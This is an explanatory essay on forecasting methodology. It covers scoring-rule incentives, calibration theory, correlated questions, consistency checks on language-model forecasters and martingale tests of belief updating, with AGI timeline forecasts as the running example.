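A small adjustment can make a proper score improper. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site also used to recruit superforecasters. The site averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question was open, so if the question resolved early, only the days up to then counted.

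Suppose a forecaster believes that a company has a 10% chance of announcing a product within two weeks, and that otherwise the question will resolve no after a year. If the announcement comes, the forecast for those two weeks makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected penalty for reporting x during the first two weeks is therefore

0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x²

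which is smallest when

x = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% should report 74% to get the best expected score. If the event had a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance after that, the best report for that day would be 88%. Many questions about AI have roughly this form because a release or an announcement can settle them at any moment. The solution is to divide the score by the planned length of the question, even if it resolves early. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and that its private platform for superforecasters used a proper rule. It had also raised the problem during a US intelligence research agency's earlier forecasting programme, but the other participants had voted not to correct it.

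Forecasters can also improve their average score by choosing which questions to answer. Someone who reports a true probability of q expects a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is highest, and therefore worst, at 50%. A person whose average is 0.16 therefore has an incentive to skip every question where the probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know it exactly. Other people often need the most help with those questions.

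Prizes for the top few places encourage forecasters to take risks instead. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest between 30 ordinary forecasters and one who knew the true probabilities. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the answers.

The incentive to gamble is stronger when many questions depend on the same thing, as AI questions depend on the pace of progress. Paleka and colleagues analyse an example with coins in which every event has a two-in-three chance in one state of the world and a one-in-three chance in the other, and the two states are equally likely. We can think of the states as fast and slow AI progress. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and gets a log score of −0.69 per question. A gambler who assumes fast progress says two in three throughout, and averages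 −0.64 if that assumption is right and −0.87 if it is wrong. With enough questions and a gambler on each side, one of the gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

Mistakes in recording outcomes distort the incentives too. Forecasters who want a good score should report the probability that the judge will record a yes, which may differ from the probability of the event. If the judge gets 2% of outcomes wrong at random, an event with a probability of 0.1% has a chance of being recorded as a yes of

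0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.02 = 2.1%

Reporting 2.1% instead of 0.1% reduces a forecaster's expected penalty from 0.146 to 0.102 under the log score, but only from 0.0209 to 0.0205 under the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues show that, with errors of this kind, forecasters can improve their expected log score by keeping every probability between some minimum and the matching maximum. They cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decides the outcomes, so the rate in this example is realistic.

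### Comparing people who answered different questions

Raw scores can mislead when people have answered different questions. Someone who gives 5% to events that happen 5% of the time will average 0.0475 under the Brier score, and someone who gives 50% to coin tosses will average 0.25. The first forecaster appears to be five times as good, even though both gave the correct probabilities.

Assigning questions at random prevents forecasters from choosing the easy ones. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Karger and colleagues in which each person answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. Differences in difficulty should even out across a large group, though one person may still get unusually hard questions.

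On a public site, where people choose their own questions, the scorer can compare each forecast with others on the same question. Metaculus's peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else. If the tournament's two medians for olympiad gold had been the only entries, the experts' median would have scored +132 and the superforecasters' −132. Forecasters can't change other people's scores, so subtracting those scores doesn't affect which probability is best to report.

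A relative score depends on who else takes part. A forecast of 5% for olympiad gold would have scored +78 against people who all said 2.3%, and −54 against people who all said 8.6%. Relative scoring can also reward copying. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who reports the average of the other forecasts will never have a worse Brier score than those forecasters have on average. So if a site adds up relative scores over all questions, forecasters can gain by copying the crowd on every question they know nothing about. One of the two, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer could reach the site's top 100 within a few months by doing this.

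ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasters, adjusts scores for question difficulty. It estimates the difficulty of the questions and the skill of the forecasters together, using questions that several forecasters answered. Suppose Ana averages 0.05 on questions where a typical forecaster gets 0.06, and Ben averages 0.20 on questions where a typical forecaster gets 0.26. Ana has the better (lower) raw score, but Ben ranks higher after the adjustment because he beats the typical forecaster by 0.06 and Ana does so by only 0.01.

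That is fairer than comparing 0.05 with 0.20, but it treats a hard question as adding the same amount to everyone's score. Ana could have beaten the typical forecaster by at most 0.06, even with perfect forecasts, while Ben beat the typical forecaster by 0.06 with a fairly ordinary performance. So the adjustment can still favour people who happened to answer more uncertain questions.

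## What does calibration show when no two events are alike?

A forecaster's average score depends partly on calibration, which is how closely their percentages match how often the events happened. We can measure calibration even for one-off events, such as AI's first olympiad gold, by grouping events that were given similar probabilities. For example, we can collect every event to which a forecaster gave about 30% and count how many of them happened. The group might include an election, a lawsuit and the release of an AI model. Dawid points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that this resembles the frequency definition of probability but doesn't need repeated trials under constant conditions.

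The usual way to measure calibration is to sort forecasts into bins, such as 25% to 35%, and compare the typical forecast in each bin with the proportion of events that occurred. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote results from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came about 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came about 12% of the time. Both groups' probabilities were much too high, and this comparison doesn't require any two scenarios to be alike.

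### Adding up the forecasts

Höltgen's version of calibration needs no bins. It requires the forecasts over a chosen set of events to add up to the number of those events that happen. Someone who gives 10%, 40% and 50% to three events is calibrated over the three if exactly one happens.

Such a count is useful to people who face many decisions with similar stakes. Suppose a company is following 50 bills that might restrict its AI products. Preparing for a bill costs $1 million, and being unprepared for one that passes costs $4 million, so the company should prepare whenever the chance of passing is above 25%. Thirty of the bills have forecasts below 25%, and those forecasts add up to 3. If the forecasts are calibrated over those thirty, exactly three will pass. Whichever three they are, ignoring all thirty bills will cost $12 million, while preparing for all thirty would cost $30 million.

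This works only if the bills would be about equally costly. If one of the thirty would bankrupt the company, knowing that three will pass is of little help. Höltgen therefore requires calibration over each group of events with equal stakes, and proves that a person's total benefit will then equal the total they expected. If this holds for each of the policies they are comparing, the one with the highest expected benefit will turn out best. The requirement becomes stricter as the number of policies grows, and the forecasts would have to be perfect to guarantee the best of all possible combinations of decisions.

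The choice of set also matters because errors can cancel out. Someone who gave 0% to ten events that happened and 100% to ten that didn't is calibrated over all 20, since the average forecast and the share of events that happened are both 50%. Checking each bin separately reveals the errors. It also helps companies with different costs, since one may start preparing at 10% and another at 60%, and each needs forecasts that are reliable near its own threshold.

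Human extinction doesn't belong to a large group of events with equal stakes. When a forecast is assessed on a single event, it can be calibrated only if it is 0 or 1, because the event either happens or it doesn't. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few very serious decisions, and suggests being more risk-averse in those cases.

Höltgen also argues from sampling that good calibration in the past gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to trust a single new forecast. Suppose a method's forecasts are 20 percentage points too high on average over a large population of questions. Fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 questions would show an error smaller than 5 points. A good record on 500 questions is therefore strong evidence about how the method performs on the population they came from, provided the sample is unbiased. But the calculation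 cannot show whether questions about extinction belong to the same population as questions about elections and product releases.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be calibrated and still be of little use. To see how, we can split the Brier score into parts. Suppose a forecaster answered 20 questions with these results:

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency |
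|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Eight of the 20 events happened, so the base rate is 40%. The average Brier score is

calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and the frequency in its group. Both gaps are 0.1, which gives 0.01. Discrimination is the average squared gap between a group's frequency and the base rate. Both of those gaps are 0.3, which gives 0.09. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and depends only on the questions. The total is

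0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16

Someone who answered 40% to every question would have had no calibration error, but also no discrimination and a worse score of 0.24.

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, combine the last two parts into one, called refinement, which is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15 here. This is the best score a forecaster can get by sorting the questions into the same two groups. They show that every proper score splits into calibration and refinement. If a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every other proper score with bounded penalties, which excludes the log score. But which of two forecasters has better refinement can depend on the score.

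The split adds no information about a single question. If the only event in the set happens, the base rate is 100%, so uncertainty and discrimination are both zero. The entire penalty for any forecast below 100% then counts as calibration error, including the superforecasters' 0.955 on olympiad gold.

Paleka and colleagues use a papal election to show that a forecast can be useful and badly calibrated. A forecaster gives each of the hundred cardinals in the conclave a probability of becoming pope. Someone who knows nothing about them gives each one 1%, and is perfectly calibrated because one of the hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is badly calibrated, because 20% of the events in the 10% bin happened and none in the 0.5% bin did.

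The informed forecaster nevertheless has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. The informed probabilities across all hundred questions also sum to almost exactly one, matching the one pope elected, so the poor calibration appears only in the bins. It was unavoidable in the front-runners' bin because at most one of the five could win, so the frequency had to be either 0% or 20% and could not match the forecast of 10%.

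### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

Dawid proved that coherent forecasters must expect to be calibrated in the long run. Suppose a coherent forecaster gives one probability at a time and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Somebody then selects forecasts to check, using any rule that doesn't depend on the outcome of the forecast being selected, such as "every forecast near 30%" or "every forecast made just after a surprise". The forecaster must be certain that, as the selected group grows without limit, the gap between its average forecast and the proportion of its events that happen will shrink to zero.

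The proof defines the error in each forecast as the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability. The forecaster expects each error to be zero on average, because the probability already reflects everything known at the time. The running total of the errors is therefore a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Positive and negative errors largely cancel, so the average error shrinks to zero as the number of forecasts grows. This holds for events of any kind, even if they influence one another.

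Dawid found this result troubling. Suppose that for each of 100 quantities, a forecaster names a value they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, and the true figure is above it 80 times. If the forecaster is coherent and learns each answer before naming the next value, they must treat the results like 100 tosses of a fair coin, which would come up heads 80 or more times less than once in a billion attempts. Anyone else would conclude that the forecaster guesses too low. The forecaster can't conclude this, because they gave lasting bias a probability of zero from the start.

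The statistician Joseph Kadane replied in a comment published with the paper that the theorem concerns an infinite future, so no finite run of results contradicts it. He also doubted that anybody could state in advance how they would respond to every possible discovery, as the set-up requires. Both points are fair, but a forecaster can still expect to be calibrated and turn out not to be. Dawid had wondered whether some coherent forecaster could stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed that none can, because for any such forecaster there is a possible sequence of events on which they would be miscalibrated. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) adds that, in a topological sense of "typical", calibration fails for most of the sequences of events a forecaster might face.

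Any coherent forecaster must believe that they are calibrated, whether they put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% or 3%. That belief is therefore poor evidence that they are.

### Looking calibrated without knowing anything

A good record is better evidence of knowledge than the forecaster's own belief, but even perfect calibration doesn't prove knowledge. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens.

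Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the outcomes. If Nature can predict each forecast, it can easily make the forecasts miscalibrated by causing the event whenever the forecast is below 50% and preventing it otherwise. The forecaster must therefore choose forecasts partly at random, and Nature must settle each outcome before seeing the forecast.

Now suppose that Nature had to announce its whole strategy in advance, including any randomisation. Whatever the strategy, the forecaster could calculate the probability of each event, round it to the nearest percentage point, and be almost perfectly calibrated over a long run. The minimax theorem of game theory, which applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster can do just as well on average without hearing the strategy, by using a randomised method that requires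 no knowledge of the weather, politics or AI.

Other tests have the same weakness. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts and almost always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster can use a randomised method to pass any such test almost as reliably.

These theorems do less to undermine a short record, because nobody could rely on their method to fake calibration on a few dozen AI questions. Foster and Vohra's bound on the total calibration error over T forecasts grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so the bound on the error per forecast falls only with the cube root of T. Cutting that bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as many forecasts. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, from October 2026, continues the effort to lower the exponent.

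A much simpler trick, which could work on a few dozen questions, is to notice that about a fifth of the questions on a site resolve yes and answer 20% every time. A forecaster who does this will be roughly calibrated, and only their lack of discrimination will reveal that they know nothing else. Bad calibration over many independent questions is good evidence against a forecaster. If a forecaster is well calibrated, readers can take their percentages at face value on questions of that kind, but they also have to look at discrimination to learn whether the forecaster understands AI.

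### Twenty questions that count as two

The conclave produced a hundred resolved questions, but only one man was elected. AI questions can have a milder form of this problem, because faster progress makes many milestones arrive early together. (A hundred weekly forecasts of one event are not a hundred events either.)

Survey statisticians deal with similar groups of observations, such as neighbours who resemble one another. Suppose n outcomes each have variance v, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is

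v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the outcomes were independent, it would be v/n. The n correlated outcomes are therefore worth as much, for estimating an average, as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) derives a more general version of the formula from a statistical model and describes it as conservative. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 20/10.5, or 1.9. That correlation is high but not absurd. It means that two events, each with a 50% chance, would turn out the same way 75% of the time, compared with 50% if independent.

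| Correlation between questions | 20 questions are worth | 200 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between questions is r, any number of them provides at most as much information as 1/r independent questions. If r is 0.5, adding 180 more questions about the same few years of AI progress would barely help.

Suppose a forecaster gave 30% to each of 20 milestones, and ten of them happened instead of the expected six. If the milestones were independent and the forecaster's probabilities were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of ten or more happening, and we would begin to suspect that the forecaster underestimates AI. If every pair of milestones had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the count would rise from 2 to 6.6, and an excess of four would be unremarkable.

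Feedback between forecasts strongly affects whether a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. In Dawid's set-up, the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, so by the forecaster's own probabilities the errors are uncorrelated even if the events are strongly related. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament answered questions about several decades without that feedback. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that a coherent forecaster who gets no feedback and regards the events as exchangeable expects to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent.

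The honest forecaster described earlier says 50% for every event because fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each event has a two-in-three chance if progress is fast and a one-in-three chance if it is slow. With enough questions, either about two thirds or about one third of the events will happen, so the forecaster can be nearly certain in advance of looking miscalibrated. The correlation between any two events is only 1/9, but that is enough that no number of questions can provide more evidence about calibration than nine independent ones would.

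Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecasting date, so that one large surprise cannot affect every result. For AI, this means waiting through several phases of progress. The correlation is also hard to estimate without several periods to compare, and the 0.5 used here is only an illustration. Because the formula concerns the average, twenty related questions from a single period can still show whether a forecaster knew which milestones would come first.

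### Training and recalibration

Many people's probability estimates are systematically wrong, and practice may correct this. Greenberg's app, made with Open Philanthropy, gives users thousands of questions on topics such as trivia, simple math and politics. It scores each answer immediately and plots how often the user was right at each level of confidence. A user who is right only 70% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure can learn to say 70%. This teaches users how often they are right when they feel a given level of confidence, but it teaches them nothing about AI. It helps with AI forecasts only if their confidence is wrong in the same way on questions about AI.

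Good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, describe experiments in which people chose between two answers and said how sure they were. They tended to be overconfident when the questions were hard (around 60% of answers correct) and underconfident when they were easy (around 80%). One plausible explanation is that people expect a certain level of difficulty and adjust their confidence too little when the questions are harder or easier than that. Someone who had learned from hard trivia to lower all their probabilities would then be worse calibrated on easy questions. Kadane and Fischhoff think the best way to improve calibration is prompt, unambiguous feedback, which forecasters of extinction cannot get.

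Statistical recalibration adjusts probabilities after the forecaster has given them. In the table of 20 questions, events given 20% happened 10% of the time, and events given 80% happened 70% of the time. Replacing 20% with 10% and 80% with 70% would have improved the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. All of the gain comes from calibration, because each group still contains the same questions.

The same replacement can't apply to everything the forecaster says. If they give an event 20%, they must give its opposite 80%. The adjusted figures would be 10% and 70%, which add up to only 80%. Kadane and Fischhoff prove that this difficulty is general. Suppose someone divides the future into n equally likely possibilities, exactly one of which will happen, and f is the adjustment. The adjusted probabilities must still add up to 1, so

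n × f(1/n) = 1

and f(1/n) is just 1/n. Any k of the possibilities together must then keep the probability k/n. An adjustment that depends only on the stated number, and that keeps coherent forecasts coherent, therefore changes nothing.

We can correct a forecaster's bias by adjusting their probabilities differently for different kinds of event. If they regularly exaggerate the chance of change, we can lower their probabilities for change and raise those for no change by the same amount. But we then have to decide which events share the bias, which is the reference class problem again, applied to the forecaster's errors.

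Dawid raises another objection to forecasters who recalibrate themselves. If they knew their record when they chose 20%, and were coherent, they had already taken it into account, so changing the figure to 10% because of that record is incoherent. Dawid answers that forecasters should give up some coherence and treat their own probabilities as provisional, much as a hospital would replace a diagnostic system that kept making mistakes. This seems right for human forecasters, who rarely take full account of their records. The objection doesn't apply to a reader who adjusts another person's forecasts.

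The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning olympiad gold, which then happened. How far this should change their 0.38% for extinction caused by AI depends on why that number was low. If they doubted that AI would become powerful this century, the medal is some evidence that they should raise it. If they expected powerful AI but thought people would keep control of it, a result in a mathematics contest gives them little reason to raise it.

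## Which forecasts can be faulted before the outcome is known?

Scoring forecasts and checking their calibration require outcomes, but some mistakes can be found before then, because a person's forecasts must be consistent with one another and with the forecasts that person makes later. Measure theory gives the exact conditions for this consistency.

### Outcomes, events and a measure

Kolmogorov began with a set of possible outcomes. For a forecast of when AGI will arrive, each outcome could be an exact moment or "never". He then chose a collection of events, which are sets of outcomes, such as all the moments before the end of 2030. The collection must contain the opposite of each of its events and the combination of any finite or endless list of them. A measure with a total of 1 then assigns each event a probability.

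This version handles continuous quantities such as time, which the finite rules do not. The year 2030 can have a probability of 8% even though each instant in it has a probability of 0, just as a line has a length although its points have none.

It also extends the addition rule to infinite lists of mutually exclusive outcomes. Under the finite rule, a forecaster could be certain that AGI will arrive one day and still give 0% to every particular year. The extended rule forbids this. Someone who gives 25% to "never" must give arrival by a deadline a probability that approaches 75% as the deadline moves further into the future. De Finetti refused to require the extension, since no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone who follows the finite rule but breaks the extended one.

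The third addition concerns information. The usual ratio for conditional probability fails when the condition has probability 0, such as a continuous quantity taking an exact value. Kolmogorov's theory treats information as a collection of events that the forecaster already knows to have happened or not to have happened. A conditional probability is then a rule that gives a credence in an event for each thing the forecaster might learn, and these credences must average out to the event's original probability. The collection grows over time and never loses an event.

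Probability theory doesn't specify what the numbers mean or which probability measure to use. But if all of a person's forecasts come from the same measure, whichever it is, they must pass certain tests that can be applied before the outcome is known.

### Forecasts made at the same time

One kind of test compares answers to related questions. Metaculus users gave American restrictions on computing capacity a 30% chance if machines reach parity by 2040 and 15% if they don't, and they gave parity a 96% chance. Anyone who holds all three views must give restrictions, with no condition attached, a probability of

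0.96 × 30% + 0.04 × 15% = 29.4%

An answer of 40% would be a mistake whether or not the restrictions come. The sceptic's one-in-a-million figure for AI extinction fails the same check because it clashed with their own view of a cyberattack.

These checks apply to individuals. The medians of a group can fail them even if every member passes. Suppose three people divide their probability between AGI before 2040, AGI later and no AGI. One gives 60%, 30% and 10%, another 10%, 60% and 30%, and the last 30%, 10% and 60%. All three medians are 30%, which adds up to only 90%. (Averages don't have this defect.)

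Most recent work on consistency tests large language models. People remember their answer to a question when asked its opposite, but a researcher can ask a model each question with no record of its earlier answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models this way on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. For example, giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 75% would count as a strong inconsistency.

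| Check | Requirement | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | The two probabilities add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | The same question gets the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals | Forecasts of a total never fall as the date gets later | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

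GPT-4, the stronger model, did much better on everything except Bayes' rule. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks and measured each failure by arbitrage, meaning the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The bets follow the log score. A trader who moves a price from f to p earns ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The trader's best move is to change these to 44.95% and 55.05%, which earns

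event happens: ln(0.4495/0.5) + ln(0.4495/0.4) = 0.01

event does not happen: ln(0.5505/0.5) + ln(0.5505/0.6) = 0.01

Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by 10 percentage points, but they guarantee the trader 0.057. Like the log score, this measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) instead calculates the guaranteed profit per dollar staked on ordinary tickets, which is 5 cents for both pairs. That profit is zero exactly when some probability measure fits all the forecaster's answers, so no other consistency test can fault answers that pass this one.

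Paleka and colleagues then asked whether consistent models were also accurate. They used about 1,200 questions that had resolved by August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score across the models they tested. Lower is better for both, so a positive number means the more consistent models forecast better.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
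|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposites | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" lies within its limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Conditional probabilities were the best guide, and some simple checks were nearly useless. The overall figures are less impressive than they look, because a better model tends to be better at everything. Error rates on a general multiple-choice exam, with no forecasting in it, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. (A second measure of inconsistency did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

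A stricter test is to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with those the trader would have chosen. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

Newer findings are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already reliably handle events that exclude or imply one another. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues found plenty of inconsistency when OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with access to web search, answered related questions separately. For each question, they generated its opposite, a set of rival outcomes and a chain of broader and narrower versions. GPT-5.1 forecast them all, and a smaller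 model trained by the team then revised the forecasts after reading them and their reasoning. The team compared this method with simpler remedies on nearly 1,600 questions from mid-2026.

| Remedy | Change in Brier score | Change in violations (opposites and rival outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model revises forecasts using the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
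| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without extra training | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of the remedies made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one of those made them less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its accuracy improved by only 2.7%, compared with 9.3% otherwise. Inconsistency seems to come mainly from careless use of evidence, which correcting the numbers alone does little to fix.

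### Forecasts of the same event at different times

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance and is waiting for an important test result. There is a 25% chance of a good result, which would raise the forecast to 50%, and a 75% chance of a poor one, which would lower it to 10%. On average the new forecast will be

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

which is the present one. If the average were 25%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 25%. A coherent forecaster's credences in a fixed event therefore form a martingale, as long as the forecaster forgets nothing and expects to revise them by conditioning on what they learn.

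Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence. The uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a credence goes from p to q, its movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

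The forecaster already knows p and expects q to equal p on average, so the right-hand side has an expected value of zero. The same holds for every later step, so expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives. A forecaster who keeps changing their mind without becoming surer is probably making a mistake.

Take a forecaster whose credence in AGI by some date goes from 0.10 to 0.30, then 0.25, then 0.50.

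| Step | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.0400 | −0.1200 | 0.1600 |
| 0.30 to 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | −0.0200 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 | 0.1250 |
| Total | 0.105 | −0.16 | 0.265 |

The forecaster has moved a fair distance and ended up less certain than at the start, so the excess is 0.265 instead of zero. That proves little, because the excess has to be zero only on average. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% can reach 50% up to one time in five. Augenblick and Rabin also calculate that there is at most a 5% chance that such a forecaster will move more than 1.64 in total before the question resolves. This forecaster has moved 0.105 so far. A single path with very little movement can't prove irrationality either, since some rational forecasters approach certainty in tiny steps.

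The test becomes useful when it combines many paths, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only if the total movement is at least 3. For a question that eventually resolves, expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty, which is 0.029 for a forecast of 3%. Reaching 3 would therefore take about 100 resolved questions with forecasts like the experts' 3% for extinction, or about 800 with forecasts like the superforecasters'.

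More than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, providing enough data to test whether forecasts moved more than their uncertainty fell. They moved 20% more, as happens when people overreact to news or forget what they knew before. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to repeat this on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess movement after Augenblick and Rabin removed the rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The test can't fault a change from a forecast p of 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero and any change passes.

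He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, ran a simpler test on six language models. Another model rated how strongly each one believed an answer as it reasoned, and the researchers checked whether the earlier belief predicted the next change in belief. Earlier beliefs should not predict later changes, but when the models reasoned step by step, stronger beliefs tended to rise further in 51 of 54 set-ups. On forecasting questions, the set-ups with more predictable changes also had worse Brier scores. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that errors in measuring beliefs bias both this test and Augenblick and Rabin's. However, random errors would make strong beliefs seem to weaken, so they are unlikely to explain the rises that He and colleagues found.

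Forecasts of AGI often spread probability over many years, and a single credence discards most of that information. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, provide a test for a sequence of whole distributions. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random date from the second forecast, and find its percentile in the first. A date that the first forecast gave a 30% chance of AGI arriving by is at the 30th percentile.
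2. Do the same for each later pair of neighbouring forecasts. For the last forecast, use the actual date once somebody knows it.
3. Check whether the percentiles look like independent random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100.

A coherent forecaster's present distribution is the average of the distributions they might hold next. Over many revisions, dates drawn at random from each new forecast should therefore be spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecast before it. In 2026 the Metaculus median for the first general AI system moved from February 2033 to November 2030. Between half and three quarters of the dates drawn from the newer forecast would fall before the old median. One such shift is unremarkable, but if every revision had the same effect, low percentiles would turn up too often.

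The test can also catch mistakes that don't affect the average. In one of Wilkinson and Ferro's examples, a forecaster predicts a quantity correctly on average but thinks each future shock is twice as variable as it is. The averages form a martingale, so a test of the averages alone would miss the error, but the percentiles reveal it by bunching in the middle. In another example, neighbouring forecasts pass the test, and only comparing the first with the third reveals the error. With only a few revisions, the test will rarely have enough evidence to reject any forecasts.

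### Are shrinking AGI timelines a sign of irrationality?

People often complain that AGI timelines keep getting shorter in a way that anyone could have predicted. Yudkowsky has described watching others slowly update in directions that were obvious to him years earlier, and wondered whether Metaculus users would do better to predict what their own forecast will be in the future.

The complaint would be correct if forecasters could predict the average change. But a martingale can move in one direction most of the time, provided the rare moves in the other direction are large enough. Deadlines create this pattern automatically. Suppose an AI incident has a 5% chance of happening in each of the next eight quarters. The probability that it happens by the end of the eighth quarter starts at 34% and falls to 30% after one quarter without an incident. It keeps falling unless the incident happens,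 when it jumps to 100%. There is about a two-in-three chance that the incident doesn't happen and the forecast only falls.

The same thing can happen with forecasts of AGI dates. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that progress is fast and AGI will arrive in 2030, and otherwise expects it in 2060. AI is certain to pass each year's milestone if progress is fast, and has a 50% chance of passing each one if progress is slow.

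| | Chance | Credence in fast progress | Average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 80% | 2036 |
| AI passes this year's milestone | 90% | 89% | 2033.3 |
| AI fails | 10% | 0% | 2060 |

The forecaster's average date has a 90% chance of getting earlier over the next year, and an 85% chance of doing so two years in a row. An onlooker who predicted shorter timelines would usually be right. Yet the forecaster has made no mistake, because the expected value of next year's average date is 0.9 × 2033.3 + 0.1 × 2060, which comes to 2036, the same as the current average.

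The forecaster's median date, by contrast, is 2030 today. It will stay there if AI passes and jump to 2060 if AI fails, so next year's median will on average be 2033. Most published AGI timelines are medians, which need not form a martingale. The probability of AGI by a fixed date is a better check for predictable updating.

This reply shows only that steadily shortening AGI timelines can be rational. People who adjust too slowly to evidence produce the same pattern. We could distinguish rational updating from slow adjustment by checking whether large reversals happen as often as the forecasters' own probabilities imply. This takes many separate questions, because a thousand people who shorten their timelines after the same news provide little more evidence than one.

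The dates also haven't always moved in the same direction. *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines* (2026) tracks individuals, because a group's forecast can change just because different people take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, researchers at the forecasting group AI Futures, moved their AGI dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a further change to slightly shorter timelines. Someone who had confidently predicted that timelines would shorten every year would have been wrong about these three in 2025.

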